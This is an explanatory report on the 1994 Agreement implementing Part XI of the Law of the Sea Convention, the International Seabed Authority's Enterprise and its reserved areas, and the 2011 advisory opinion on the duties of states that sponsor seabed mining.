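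Once running, the Enterprise would sign a contract with the Authority and have the same obligations as any other contractor, so it lost its ten-year exemption from charges. Section 7 lists it among the contractors whose payments could help exporters of minerals mined on land.

A contractor that gave up a reserved area has the right of first refusal on any joint venture with the Enterprise there. If the Enterprise does not apply to work the area within fifteen years, the contractor can apply for it, provided that it offers the Enterprise a partnership in good faith. The fifteen years run from the date of the reservation or the date on which the Enterprise becomes independent, whichever is later. Contractors therefore cannot apply under this rule while the Enterprise remains an office of the Secretariat.

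### Voting by chambers (section 3)

Under the Convention, the 36 members of the Council were to vote together. Some questions needed a two-thirds majority, others three-fourths, and a few required consensus. Industrial states feared that the other members would outvote them on any question that did not require consensus.

Under the Agreement, the Council first tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision on substance needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and the decision fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. The four large consumers of seabed metals form one chamber, the four large investors another and the four major exporters a third. The developing states in the other two groups, which have six seats for special interests and 18 for regional balance, form the fourth. A developed country in a regional seat votes but belongs to no chamber.

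Three of the four investor states can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support. Most of the developing states together can do the same, although they seldom need to because they usually have enough votes to deny a two-thirds majority. The Agreement also kept the Convention's consensus requirements, including the one for adopting mining regulations, so any single Council member can block those regulations.

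The Agreement reserves one of the four consumer seats for the state that had the largest economy "on the date of entry into force of the Convention", if that state wants it. The Convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, so the seat is permanently available to the United States, although the text does not name it, and will not pass to China if China's economy becomes larger. The Convention had already reserved a seat for the largest consumer of the metals, but which state that was could change. The Agreement similarly reserves a seat for the largest economy in Eastern Europe.

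The Assembly lost power to the Council. It now sets general policy in collaboration with the Council, and on any matter within the Council's competence it can only accept the Council's recommendation or send it back.

Under a separate rule, the Council must approve any plan of work that the Legal and Technical Commission recommends unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in every chamber. When all 36 members vote, a rejection takes 24 votes, including at least three from each of the small chambers. Two investor states can therefore prevent a plan's rejection even if the other 34 members vote against the plan. If the Council takes no decision within the prescribed period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved automatically.

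The 1994 rule on recommended plans helped applicants less than it appears to. Under the 1982 text, a single friendly government other than the sponsor could already prevent the rejection of a plan the Commission had recommended. Since 1994, this has taken two members of the same small chamber, though the sponsor can now be one of them. The Agreement helped applicants more when the Commission did not recommend their plan, because the Council could now approve it with 24 of 36 votes instead of 27, as long as no chamber objected. The Commission decides by simple majority, so if all 41 of its current members voted, 21 could recommend a plan that the Council would then find very hard to reject.

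### Amendments, technology and output (sections 4 to 6)

Section 4 abolished the review conference. The Assembly may now review the mining system at any time, but only if the Council recommends it, and any amendment must follow the Convention's ordinary procedure.

That procedure meets the American objection only in part. Under Articles 314 and 316 of the Convention, the Council and then the Assembly must approve an amendment to the seabed rules, and it binds every member a year after three-fourths of them have ratified it, so a country can still be bound by an amendment it never ratified. The Council must approve such amendments by consensus, so the United States could use its seat to block one. But the delegate in that seat would take instructions from the President, and an amendment that the President accepted could bind the country without the Senate vote that Reagan's January statement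 had specifically asked for.

Section 5 ended the compulsory sale of technology. The Enterprise and developing states must seek equipment on the open market or through joint ventures. If they cannot obtain it, the Authority may ask contractors and their sponsoring states to help them do so on fair commercial terms that protect intellectual property. States have undertaken to cooperate "fully and effectively", but no contractor can lose its contract simply for declining to sell.

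Section 6 removed the nickel ceiling and the production authorisations that went with it. World trade rules now apply to seabed minerals. States may not subsidise seabed mining beyond what those rules allow, or favour seabed metal over metal from land through tariffs or other preferences. A contractor that accepts a forbidden subsidy violates the fundamental terms of its contract.

Exporters on land therefore gave up a limit on the quantity of competing metal in return for a promise that it would not be artificially cheap. A seabed miner with genuinely lower costs can still take their whole market. During the consultations, some delegations doubted that these principles were an adequate substitute for the production ceiling.

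### Money (sections 7 to 9)

Section 7 replaced the promised compensation system with an assistance fund for developing countries whose export earnings are seriously harmed by seabed mining. The fund can draw only on voluntary contributions and on contractors' payments left over after the Authority covers its running costs. Without mining, it will have little or nothing to distribute.

Section 8 deleted the royalty rates and profit shares that the Convention had fixed, and left the Authority to set new ones. Payments must be fair to both sides, simple to administer, and within the range that land-based miners of the same metals pay. If the Authority later changes them, an existing contractor can choose to keep its old terms. Contractors owe an annual fee only once commercial production starts, whereas the Convention charged $1 million a year from the start of the contract, or $25 million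 for a company that explored for 25 years without mining.

Section 9 created the Finance Committee, whose 15 members decide questions of substance by consensus. The five largest contributors to the Authority's budget have seats on it until the Authority can cover its own expenses. The Council and the Assembly must base any decision with financial implications on the committee's recommendations, so each of the five can hold up spending.

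| Matter | Convention, 1982 | Agreement, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise's first mine | States lend half the cost without interest and guarantee the other half | States have no obligation to pay |
| Enterprise's start | Alone or in joint ventures | Joint ventures only |
| Enterprise's charges | None for up to ten years after production begins | Same obligations as other contractors |
| Technology | Contractors must supply it on fair terms if the market does not | Open market or joint venture; the Authority may request cooperation |
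| Output | Ceiling tied to growth in nickel consumption | No ceiling; trade rules and limits on subsidies |
| Exporters on land | Compensation or other assistance, mostly unfunded | Assistance fund from surplus payments and donations |
| Contractors' payments | Rates fixed in the treaty; $1 million a year from the start of the contract | Principles only; annual fee from the start of production |
| Application fee | $500,000 | $250,000 for exploration or mining alone |
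| Council votes on substance | Two-thirds, three-fourths or consensus, depending on the subject | Two-thirds with no chamber opposed, or consensus where the Convention requires it |
| Recommended plan of work | Passes unless the Council rejects it by consensus | Passes unless two-thirds and a majority of every chamber reject it |
| Review of the system | Conference 15 years after the first mine; three-fourths of states can change the system for all | Assembly may review at any time if the Council recommends it; ordinary amendment procedure |

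### An amendment under another name

The negotiators had to change a treaty that was not yet in force. They could not use its amendment procedure because it depended on a Council and an Assembly that did not yet exist. An ordinary protocol would have required every government that had ratified the Convention to go back to its legislature. Some would not have done so, leaving two sets of rules for the same seabed.

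In April 1993 the negotiators considered four legal forms, including a protocol, an agreement on interpretation and an interim regime to last until mining was near. They agreed that the result had to be binding, avoid creating two regimes, and respect the position of states that had already ratified. They chose an "implementing agreement", an idea from the first phase of the talks.

Article 1 of the Agreement commits the parties to implement Part XI "in accordance with this Agreement". Article 2 makes the Agreement and Part XI a single instrument, and the Agreement prevails wherever they conflict. The UN General Assembly affirmed this in the resolution adopting the Agreement. Any state that ratified the Convention after 28 July 1994 automatically accepted the Agreement, and no state could accept the Agreement without also accepting the Convention.

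Countries that had already ratified the Convention could consent to the Agreement with little further action. For example, a country that had ratified in 1985 and voted for the Agreement in the General Assembly began applying it provisionally on 16 November 1994, unless it gave written notice that it would not. If it also signed under a simplified procedure, it counted as having consented to be bound from 28 July 1995, unless it opted out in writing before then.

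The 1994 Agreement in substance amended the Convention, because it switched off some of the Convention's articles and replaced them. Calling it an implementing agreement spared governments a second round of parliamentary votes and let developing countries say that the bargain of 1982 still stood. The United Nations' record of the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) shows that the Agreement took full effect on 28 July 1996 and, in a 2024 version, had 151 parties. The Convention has about 170, so the arrangement is legally untidy: around twenty states have never formally accepted the rules under which the Authority actually works.

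### Who joined and who did not

Industrial states joined the Convention quickly: Germany in 1994, Japan and France in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. The United States co-sponsored the resolution and signed the Agreement, and President Clinton sent both texts to the Senate in October 1994, but the Senate has never voted on them. The Agreement let states that were still completing their procedures for joining take part in the Authority as provisional members until 16 November 1998 at the latest, when the United States lost its place.

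Americans still argue over whether the Agreement met Reagan's conditions. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* collects arguments that the Agreement met all of them and would give the United States a permanent Council seat with the power to block most substantive decisions. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* argues that his objections were never limited to seabed mining.

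The 1982 statements favour the first view on most points. Reagan praised the rules on navigation and overflight, and every problem he listed in July concerned the seabed. The Agreement removed compulsory technology transfer and the production ceiling, and it made access more secure. But it met the objection to amendments only in part, and it left any sharing of revenue with liberation movements to rules the Authority might later adopt. The claim about blocking power also needs qualifying. The United States alone could block new regulations and hold up spending through the Finance Committee, but it would usually need two allies in its chamber to block other decisions of substance. The Heritage Foundation has a better argument in Reagan's wish to avoid "undesirable precedents". No change to the mining terms could satisfy that wish if the precedent was an international body that controls minerals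 at all.

### Two readings of the result

According to one reading, the Agreement rescued the regime. The International Seabed Authority (2022) holds that the seabed rules were the main reason industrial states gave for rejecting the Convention, and that the Agreement resolved the outstanding differences through "significant ameliorations". The ratifications of the mid-1990s are good evidence for this, at least for Europe and Japan. Without those countries, the 1982 terms would have had much less effect than their text suggests. If all the states that voted no or abstained in 1982 had stayed out, the Enterprise would have lacked more than 60 per cent of its loans and guarantees, and the companies with the technology could have mined under national laws instead.

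The 1994 Agreement did not achieve the universal membership that the Secretary-General had wanted, because the United States, the world's largest economy, has still not joined. Its terms were designed to attract investors, but after more than thirty years nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially. This suggests that the 1982 terms were not the main obstacle in the 1980s. Reagan partly admitted this when he said that the market did not justify mining.

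The other reading is that the Agreement kept the phrase "common heritage" but removed most of what gave it effect. Nearly every provision that transferred something from rich countries to poor ones, or gave an international body an advantage over private firms, was dropped or reduced to a principle to apply later. The Enterprise kept its legal existence and its claim to the reserved areas, but lost the money and technology it would need to use them. Countries that export metals mined on land kept a right to assistance, but from a fund with no income. The vote of 121 to none does not rule out this reading, because without the Agreement developing countries would have had a treaty that they largely had to finance themselves.

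This reading goes too far if it means that the common heritage principle became empty. No state can claim the seabed or its minerals, sponsors remain responsible for their companies, and applicants still have to give up half of each site. The duty to share the proceeds equitably also survived, and section 4 forbids any amendment that would abandon the principle. If humankind benefits by receiving a share of the money, as some thought in the 1970s, the 1994 Agreement took away little except fixed royalty rates. But others thought humankind also had to take part in the mining, and the Agreement removed almost everything that would have made this possible without a partner's consent. Developing countries kept half of each surveyed site, which is valuable mainly to a company with the ships and money to mine it.

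## The Enterprise since 1994 and the areas reserved for it

In May 2026 the Enterprise consisted of an interim director-general, Eden Charles, and one research assistant, working inside the Secretariat of the International Seabed Authority. Charles, a former diplomat from Trinidad and Tobago, described it that way in the Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026). The Enterprise has no ship, capital, contract or governing board. Its only asset is its first claim on the reserved areas, and contractors sponsored by developing states have been exploring parts of them since 2011.

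### Two routes to independence

Section 2 of the 1994 Agreement requires the Council to consider separating the Enterprise from the Secretariat when another operator's plan for commercial mining is approved or when someone applies for a joint venture with the Enterprise. The Enterprise cannot bring about that approval itself, and no company has yet applied to the Authority to mine.

It can try to bring about the second by finding a partner, and the legal threshold is low. In the International Seabed Authority's *Considerations relating to a proposal by Nautilus Minerals Inc* (2013), the Secretary-General advised the Council that a proposal for a joint venture only to explore would be enough, and in theory so would a proposal for one only to market metal.

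The Council must then take up the question, and it has to decide only whether joint ventures with the Enterprise "accord with sound commercial principles". If they do, it must issue a directive that makes the Enterprise independent. The Agreement leaves unclear whether the test applies to joint ventures in general or to a particular proposal. On the general reading, the Council could approve another company's mine, conclude that joint ventures made business sense, and make the Enterprise independent before it had a partner. On the narrower reading, the Council would need a specific offer to judge. The Secretary-General thought that when an offer prompts the question, the Council should judge that offer.

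He also preferred to treat the directive as starting the company, not approving the deal. The Assembly would elect a board and a director-general, the board would re-examine the proposal, and the venture would apply separately for its plan of work. A partner that satisfied the Council would therefore still have to satisfy the board and the Legal and Technical Commission.

Neither treaty defines "sound commercial principles". The 1982 statute used the phrase to describe how the Enterprise should run its business, and in 1994 it became a condition for having a business. Charles (2019), in *Letter dated 17 December 2018 from the Special Representative*, suggested five factors: respect for the common heritage, commercial decisions free of political interference, enough revenue to cover running costs without subsidy, gradual growth, and commercial viability, which includes management, technology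 and funds. The first is a legal principle, not a commercial one. The Enterprise could meet the revenue and viability tests only through its partner, and nobody can forecast a mine's profits until the Council sets the royalties.

If the Council voted on the directive, three of the four investor states could also block it, and companies from those states would compete with the Enterprise.

Member states no longer have to pay for a first mine, so the Enterprise would contribute reserved ground to a joint venture, and its partner would provide the capital and technology and train the staff. Some potential partners have told Charles that they hesitate because the mining regulations are unfinished. The lack of final regulations also gives other companies a reason not to apply to mine, so it holds up both routes.

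### The Nautilus proposal

Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, made the first offer of a joint venture with the Enterprise in October 2012. The venture would cover eight blocks of reserved seabed in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, which Belgian, British, Russian and Chinese contractors had given up. The International Seabed Authority's *Proposal for a joint venture operation with the Enterprise* (2013) contains the draft terms. Nautilus would estimate the resources in 2013, build a preliminary financial model in 2014 and agree the commercial terms in 2015. The Council would then decide on the Enterprise's independence, and the partners would sign a binding agreement in 2016.

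Nautilus expected this work to cost $550,000, which it would pay itself, along with another $100,000 a year to the Authority. Most of it would be desk work, because the rules forbid prospecting in reserved areas and Nautilus would have to use existing public data. The draft left each side's share of the venture to be negotiated in 2015.

In return, the Authority would negotiate with Nautilus "in good faith, and with priority". The contractors that had given up the blocks had a right of first refusal on any joint venture there, but under the draft, those using it would have to pay Nautilus and the Enterprise three times their costs. On Nautilus's estimate, it would have received $1.65 million. That would hardly deter a company planning a mine, but it would give Nautilus a good return if it lost the site.

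The Secretary-General declined to let his staff negotiate because Nautilus would in effect have been bargaining with its own regulator. The interim director-general at the time was the Authority's principal legal officer, who reported to the Secretary-General, and the same small Secretariat dealt with existing and potential contractors. He offered the Council two alternatives. It could pay for a separate unit with legal, financial and technical staff, which he considered costly for a company that might never start, or it could authorise an outside representative to negotiate and report to the Council. He wanted neither option to cost member states anything, and he asked the Council to consider whether Nautilus's $100,000 a year would be enough.

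The offer also delayed applications from developing states. In February 2013 companies sponsored by Singapore and Fiji gave notice that they intended to apply for two of the reserved areas in Nautilus's proposal. In July, according to the International Seabed Authority, the Council answered that it was "premature for the Enterprise to function independently". It asked for a study of the legal, technical and financial implications, and declared that the proposal should no longer hold up applications for reserved areas.

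The Council was right to refuse these terms. For about $850,000 over three years, including the fee, one company would have gained priority over eight blocks before anyone had discussed what the Enterprise would receive. Nautilus sought protection from its creditors in 2019, so a venture signed in 2016 would soon have needed another partner. However, the Council did not explain what would have to change before it would stop considering the Enterprise's independence premature.

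### Poland's proposal and the vacant post

The principal legal officer retired on 28 February 2013, and nobody took over as interim director-general. The 1994 Agreement requires the Secretary-General to appoint one from the Authority's staff, but in 2017 the Assembly decided that an appointment was not yet appropriate. The post was still vacant on 27 April 2018, when Poland offered to negotiate a joint venture, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Considerations relating to a proposal by the Government of Poland* (2018).

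Poland wanted to explore for cobalt-rich crusts. The Secretary-General hired Charles as a special representative in August 2018, much as his predecessor had suggested in 2013, and Charles met a Polish delegation in New York for two days that December. They drafted a joint venture that would begin once both parties signed, with a fifteen-year exploration programme in five-year stages. The draft did not settle which reserved blocks the partners would explore, the two sides had yet to develop the business plan, and Poland was still preparing its legislation on pollution from seabed mining and on the Enterprise's legal status. Charles asked the Council for more time.

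Poland's chief national geologist presented the proposal on 28 February 2019 (*Statement by Professor Mariusz Orion Jędrysek*). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the proposal raised questions about benefit-sharing, transparency, liability and environmental protection. Unlike Nautilus, Poland was a party to the Convention and could have been held to its duties as a state, but it still had to explain what the Enterprise and other countries would gain. The Council has never issued a directive.

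A report by the Special Representative, published by the International Seabed Authority (2023), recommended appointing an interim director-general. One was in office by May 2024, according to the Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2024). The job now includes representing the Enterprise in the negotiations on mining rules. Charles presented a draft joint venture agreement to contractors in Goa in September 2025, for discussion only, and has begun drafting the internal rules that an independent Enterprise would need. In May 2026 he described talks with one entity, which he did not name, as "very encouraging". The talks covered exploration, mining, transport, processing and sales.

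Metal prices may help him. He reported that copper averaged $13,012 a ton in January 2026, its highest monthly figure in years, and that the International Nickel Study Group expected the nickel market to move from a surplus of 283,000 tons in 2025 to a deficit of 32,000 tons in 2026. That deficit is less than 1 per cent of world nickel use, so it is weak evidence of the lasting shortage that would benefit a seabed mine.

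### Who is exploring the reserved areas

Developing states reached the reserved areas sooner than the Enterprise did. A developing state, or a company that it sponsors and effectively controls, first notifies the Authority that it wants a particular area. The Enterprise then has six months to decide whether it will work the area itself, or a year if it replies that it is discussing a joint venture there. If it declines or does not answer, the application goes to the Legal and Technical Commission in the usual way. The applicant does not have to give up half of the area, because an earlier contractor already gave up this area from its own site.

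Seven of the 17 exploration contracts in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone are in reserved areas, and those seven cover about 500,000 square kilometres. The last column shows who was behind each contractor when it applied, and includes one later change.

| Sponsoring state | Contractor | Contract signed | Parent or partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauru | Nauru Ocean Resources | 2011 | The Metals Company, Canada (then under another name) |
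| Tonga | Tonga Offshore Mining | 2012 | Nautilus Minerals, Canada; now The Metals Company |
| Kiribati | Marawa Research and Exploration | 2015 | Government of Kiribati |
| Singapore | Ocean Mineral Singapore | 2015 | Keppel, Singapore, with a British subsidiary of Lockheed Martin as a minority shareholder |
| Cook Islands | Cook Islands Investment Corporation | 2016 | Government of the Cook Islands, with Global Sea Mineral Resources of Belgium as partner |
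| China | China Minmetals | 2017 | Chinese state |
| Jamaica | Blue Minerals Jamaica | 2021 | Blue Minerals Switzerland |

The Jamaican contract area, for example, combines parts of reserved areas that a British company, the South Korean government and the joint organisation Interoceanmetal had contributed. It covers almost 75,000 square kilometres, according to DSM Observer's *ISA Council approves Blue Minerals Jamaica Limited's plan of work* (2020), which also lists these contributors.

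In two cases, a company gave up an area and later returned to it as a developing state's partner. The Lockheed Martin subsidiary surveyed and gave up the area that Singapore's contractor now explores, and the Belgian firm did the same with the Cook Islands' area. This is legal as long as the developing state effectively controls the contractor, and both states gained a partner that already knew the area. But the companies did not have to negotiate with the Enterprise, which had the first claim to both areas.

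The sponsorship route also helps to explain why the Enterprise has no partner. A foreign company that wants a reserved area can offer the Enterprise a joint venture, wait for a Council directive and then deal with a new board. Or it can find a developing state to sponsor it. Nautilus already had a Tongan contractor in a reserved area when it approached the Enterprise.

The Enterprise has been in no position to resist. Five of the seven contracts date from the years when it had no interim director-general, and under the rules an area was released if the Enterprise did not respond within six months. The latest application came from Impossible Metals Bahrain, the subsidiary of an American firm. It reached the Secretary-General on 8 September 2025, and Charles replied the next day that he had no objection. The application was still before the Commission in May 2026. The Deep Sea Conservation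 Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, has urged the Authority to reject it.

Charles could hardly have kept the area for the Enterprise, which has no means of exploring it, and developing states are using the reserved areas as the Convention allows. But the Convention offered these areas to the Enterprise first so that countries that sponsor no contractor would benefit too, whereas the contracts now mainly benefit the seven sponsors and their partners. Charles is more worried about applications made outside the treaty, which overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of the remaining reserved areas.

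### A share of the company instead of half the site

For sulphides and crusts, the Authority's regulations of 2010 and 2012 give applicants a choice. They can divide a site and surrender half, as applicants for nodules must, or keep all of it and offer the Enterprise equity in a future joint venture. Nodules lie on the surface of the seabed, and a company can estimate them fairly well from samples and photographs. Sulphides and crusts are patchier, and sulphides extend below the seabed, so an applicant would have to do expensive drilling before it could divide a site into two parts of equal value.

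Under the equity option, the Enterprise receives at least 20 per cent of the venture. It pays nothing for half of that stake, which earns profits on the same terms as the applicant's shares. The other half earns no profits until the applicant has recovered its investment. The applicant must also offer the Enterprise a further 30 per cent to buy, so the Enterprise could own half of the venture.

Suppose a venture with $1 billion of equity distributes $100 million a year. The Enterprise would receive $10 million a year at first and $20 million once the applicant had recovered its investment. Buying the further 30 per cent would cost it $300 million, or fifteen years of income at the higher rate. Without loans from the member states, it would probably have to remain a minority owner.

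Applicants for sulphide contracts have generally chosen to offer equity. This spares the Enterprise the cost of exploring a site, but the Enterprise receives nothing unless the applicant mines. The Secretary-General noted in 2013 that it was unclear whether such an offer required the Council to decide on the Enterprise's operation. If it did, the Enterprise would not have needed Nautilus or Poland to start the process. In July 2013, the Council asked the Commission to consider whether to align the rules on equity for all three minerals (International Seabed Authority, 2013).

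### Is the Enterprise a contractor?

The draft mining regulations use the word "contractor" more than 800 times, mostly to impose duties. The 1994 Agreement applies contractors' obligations to the Enterprise, but some of the duties make no sense for a part of the Authority. *Treatment of the Enterprise in the Draft ISA Exploitation Regulations* (January 2026), by the United Kingdom and the interim Director-General of the Enterprise, compares two definitions that Charles proposed in July 2025. Both count the Enterprise as a contractor. The first would exempt it only where a regulation expressly does so, and the second wherever the context and "the provisions and the spirit" of the treaties require it.

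They preferred the first option. It would require adding exceptions to at least 39 regulations, four annexes and four other definitions, but a company or a court could then see at once which rules applied. The second would leave readers to interpret the word each time it appeared.

Most of the exceptions are simple. The Enterprise has no parent company to guarantee its liabilities and no sponsoring state, and it cannot form a joint venture with itself. It would receive training and technology rather than provide them. Annex IV of the Convention also gives it some immunity in national courts. But it would face the same environmental and safety rules, fines, and liability for damage as other contractors.

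The exception for royalties is harder to defend. Charles and the British officials argue that Annex IV still exempts the Enterprise from royalties for up to ten years, until it can support itself. But the 1994 Agreement applies contractors' obligations to the Enterprise and requires Annex IV to be read accordingly, which seems to have ended the exemption. If the Council accepted Charles and the officials' reading, the Enterprise would regain one of its lost advantages through a definition.

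Despite the equal treatment, compensation for damage would also be less certain if the Enterprise caused it. If an ordinary contractor could not pay, the Authority could turn to the contractor's parent company and perhaps its sponsoring state. The Enterprise has neither, and under Annex IV member states are not liable for its obligations merely because they are members. Its partner in a joint venture would probably be the only party able to pay.

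Many delegations supported one of the two definitions in March 2026, and in July Charles told the Council that the issue was no longer on the list of outstanding matters. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation that attends as an observer, pointed out the issue's removal when it listed gaps in the negotiations.

### Start now or wait?

The Council debated Charles's report on 20 July 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 20 July 2026* (2026) reports that delegates widely praised his work and that the Council did no more than take note of the report. The African Group asked for a clear roadmap and for details of his talks with potential partners. France considered some steps towards operation premature. Russia and India pointed out that nobody had defined sound commercial principles, and Morocco wanted enough detail on any joint venture to judge its environmental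 and other effects.

Supporters of an early start argue that the Enterprise is the only way for most developing countries to take part in mining. No African state sponsors a contractor, and few could pay for a mine, but one or more African states could form a joint venture with the Enterprise. Waiting would also leave the Enterprise fewer reserved areas, because other operators are taking them up. In 2019 Charles also argued that the Enterprise should be independent before the Council adopted mining rules that would bind it. That argument is weaker now that an interim director-general takes part in the negotiations.

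Opponents can point out that the Enterprise has no income and that the Council cannot judge a joint venture's prospects without knowing the royalties and environmental rules. China, which supports the Enterprise, called the adoption of the regulations critical to the Enterprise's effective operation. Expense is another objection. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Poland, whose own proposal would have started the Enterprise, questioned a proposed increase in the Enterprise's budget. At the time, 49 members were at least two years behind with their contributions to the Authority.

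Independence could also weaken the Enterprise's claim to the reserved areas, because it would start a fifteen-year period after which the contractors that gave up those areas could apply for them. If the Enterprise became independent in 2027, most of these contractors could apply from 2042.

The arguments for waiting are better reasons to delay a directive than to delay preparation. Lawyers, a geologist and someone who has negotiated mining contracts would cost little compared with the $30.7 million that the Secretary-General has proposed for the Authority's next two-year budget. They would also help Charles recognise a bad offer. The Enterprise will need that help most if a serious partner appears before the regulations are finished, because the partner would be taking a large risk and would expect most of the profit.

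## The 2011 advisory opinion: what a sponsoring state owes

On 10 April 2008 the Authority received applications to explore two of the areas reserved for the Enterprise and developing states. Nauru sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources, and Tonga sponsored Tonga Offshore Mining. A year later both companies asked for a postponement. In March 2010 Nauru proposed that the Council first ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber what a sponsor could owe if its contractor damaged the ocean.

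*Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), the opinion from the Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), quotes Nauru's reasons. Nauru lacked the money and skill to mine, so it could take part only through a private company. It had agreed to sponsor one on the assumption that it could protect itself from most of the potential costs. A country that allows a mine on its own land generally risks only what it already has, such as its environment, but a sponsor of seabed mining might have to pay for damage far from its shores and could end up "losing more than it actually has". If the risk was that large, Nauru argued, many developing countries could not afford to sponsor anyone, although the Convention promises to promote their participation.

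On 6 May 2010, the Council agreed without a vote to ask the Chamber three questions, which were more abstract than the detailed ones Nauru had proposed. They asked what duties a sponsor has, how far the sponsor is liable when its contractor breaks the rules, and what measures the sponsor must take to meet its responsibility. Twelve states sent written statements, and nine spoke at the hearings in September. Greenpeace and the World Wide Fund for Nature asked to take part, but the Chamber refused. The Tribunal kept their statement out of the case file, but sent copies to the governments and organisations taking part and posted it on its website.

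Eleven judges gave the opinion on 1 February 2011 and agreed on every point. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), it was the Tribunal's first completely unanimous ruling. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but governments have good reason to follow this one because the Chamber would also hear an actual dispute over sponsorship. The Authority's Assembly took note of the opinion "with appreciation" (International Seabed Authority).

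### The duty to ensure compliance

A treaty binds the states that join it, not mining companies. Sponsorship therefore requires a government to use its own law to hold a company to the treaty's rules. A government can refuse to sponsor a company, even one registered on its territory. If it agrees, Article 139 gives it the "responsibility to ensure" that the company complies.

The Chamber decided that this phrase does not require a sponsor to guarantee compliance. It compared the treaty's six official languages and found that the French and Spanish verbs, *veiller à* and *velar*, express the idea of watching over something carefully. A sponsor therefore has to use adequate means, make its best possible efforts and "do the utmost" to obtain compliance. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, or due diligence, as opposed to an obligation of result. If a contractor dumped waste where its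 contract forbids it, an obligation of result would put the sponsor in breach at once. Under due diligence, a court would ask what rules the sponsor had made, whether it had checked on the company, and what it did when it found a problem.

The judges drew on a 2010 judgment of the International Court of Justice about pulp mills on a river between Argentina and Uruguay, which held that due diligence requires both suitable rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including the monitoring of private operators. A government that passes a good mining law but never carries out inspections would fail this test.

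The effort required of a sponsoring state grows with the risk. The Chamber considered prospecting generally less risky than exploration, and exploration less risky than commercial mining, so a sponsor must supervise a contractor more closely once the contractor moves from taking samples to running a mine. Sulphides and crusts may call for a different standard from nodules. Measures that were once good enough can become inadequate as scientists learn more about the harm.

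The duty covers collecting the minerals, lifting them to the surface, and removing water and waste on board, including dumping the waste at sea. It does not cover shipping the ore to land or extracting the metals there. The judges included the shipboard work because removing the water and waste is among the most hazardous parts of the operation.

### Duties the sponsor owes directly

A sponsor also has direct duties, which do not depend on how its contractor behaves. A sponsor that has taken appropriate measures is not liable when its contractor breaks the rules, but it can still be liable for breaching its direct duties.

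One of these is to apply a precautionary approach. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration is not binding, but the Authority's exploration regulations oblige sponsors to follow this principle. The Chamber also treated precaution as part of due diligence, so it applies even where no regulation requires it. A sponsor that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" breaches its duty even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. This matters because nobody has observed the effects of seabed mining at full scale. But Principle 15 does not set a level of acceptable harm, so a government cannot use it alone to decide whether to sponsor a mine.

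Sponsors must also apply best environmental practices. This requirement comes from the Authority's 2010 sulphide regulations. The 2000 nodule regulations had asked contractors only for the best technology available to them. The Chamber thought the newer rules showed that member states had raised their standards as science advanced, so it read the same requirement into the older rules, with room for exceptions where there was a specific reason. The duties of nodule sponsors thus became stricter without any amendment by the Council, and a company that had signed its contract under the older rules could reasonably have complained.

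The 1994 Agreement requires an environmental impact assessment with every application, and the sponsor must see that the contractor carries it out. The Chamber added that states themselves must also assess harmful activities, under both Article 206 of the Convention and customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. The court in the pulp mills case had recognised the customary duty for projects that might harm a shared resource across a border, and the Chamber reasoned that this duty could also apply to the common heritage. Sponsors must also help the Authority set up monitoring, which compares a zone affected by mining with a similar zone left alone.

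Article 235 requires a sponsor to let people harmed by a contractor's pollution seek prompt and adequate compensation in its legal system. The sponsor may have to write new court procedures or rules on damages. It must also help the Authority supervise contractors. If a contractor has not shown that it can pay for and carry out an emergency order to protect the sea, the sponsor must ensure that the contractor provides a guarantee or that the Authority gets help.

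### Why a contract with the company is not enough

Nauru's representative said in the Council's debate that the country's sponsorship agreement with Nauru Ocean Resources gave the state numerous powers, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Nauru Proposal Gets Seabed Council Attention*. A small government might well prefer such an agreement to a new statute and agency, but the Chamber held that an agreement alone was not enough.

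The main reason was the text of Annex III, which excuses a sponsor only if it has adopted "laws and regulations" and taken "administrative measures". A private agreement is neither. A contract also creates duties only between its parties. If Nauru had promised to inspect the company's ships, a fishing fleet harmed by the company's waste could not have relied on that promise. Finally, outsiders could not check what the government had done, because a sponsor has to give the Authority only a certificate accepting responsibility. The sponsorship agreement can stay secret, and the rules do not require one at all.

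The judges declined to draft a model law, because each country has its own legal system and makes its own policy, but they did set some minimum requirements. A sponsoring state's laws and administrative measures must be in force for as long as the contract with the Authority, and must cover the contractor's obligations after exploration ends. Their environmental standards cannot be weaker than the Authority's. The government must keep these laws and measures under review and make the contractor's obligations enforceable. National courts must be able to enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would a judgment of their own highest court. A sponsor might also check the company's finances and technical capacity, set conditions for its certificate, supervise the company actively and impose penalties. The Chamber took note of the laws that Germany and the Czech Republic had passed.

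A sponsoring government's choices must be reasonable, made in good faith and not arbitrary, and disputes about them can come before the Chamber. The laws do not have to exist before the contractor signs its contract, so the Authority can contract with a company whose sponsor has no mining law. The sponsor is then failing in its duty from the first day of the contract.

The duty to ensure applies to all parties to the Convention, not only to sponsors. *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* (2026), a post on the website of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, argues that most parties have not begun to put the duty into national law.

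### The same duties for rich and poor sponsors

The Chamber concluded that the general rules on sponsors apply equally to developed and developing countries. Developing countries had some reason to expect lighter duties, because the Convention lets them apply for reserved areas, promises them training and requires the Authority to consider their needs. But Article 148 promotes their participation "as specifically provided for" in Part XI, and nothing in Part XI provides for lighter duties or lower liability for developing countries that act as sponsors.

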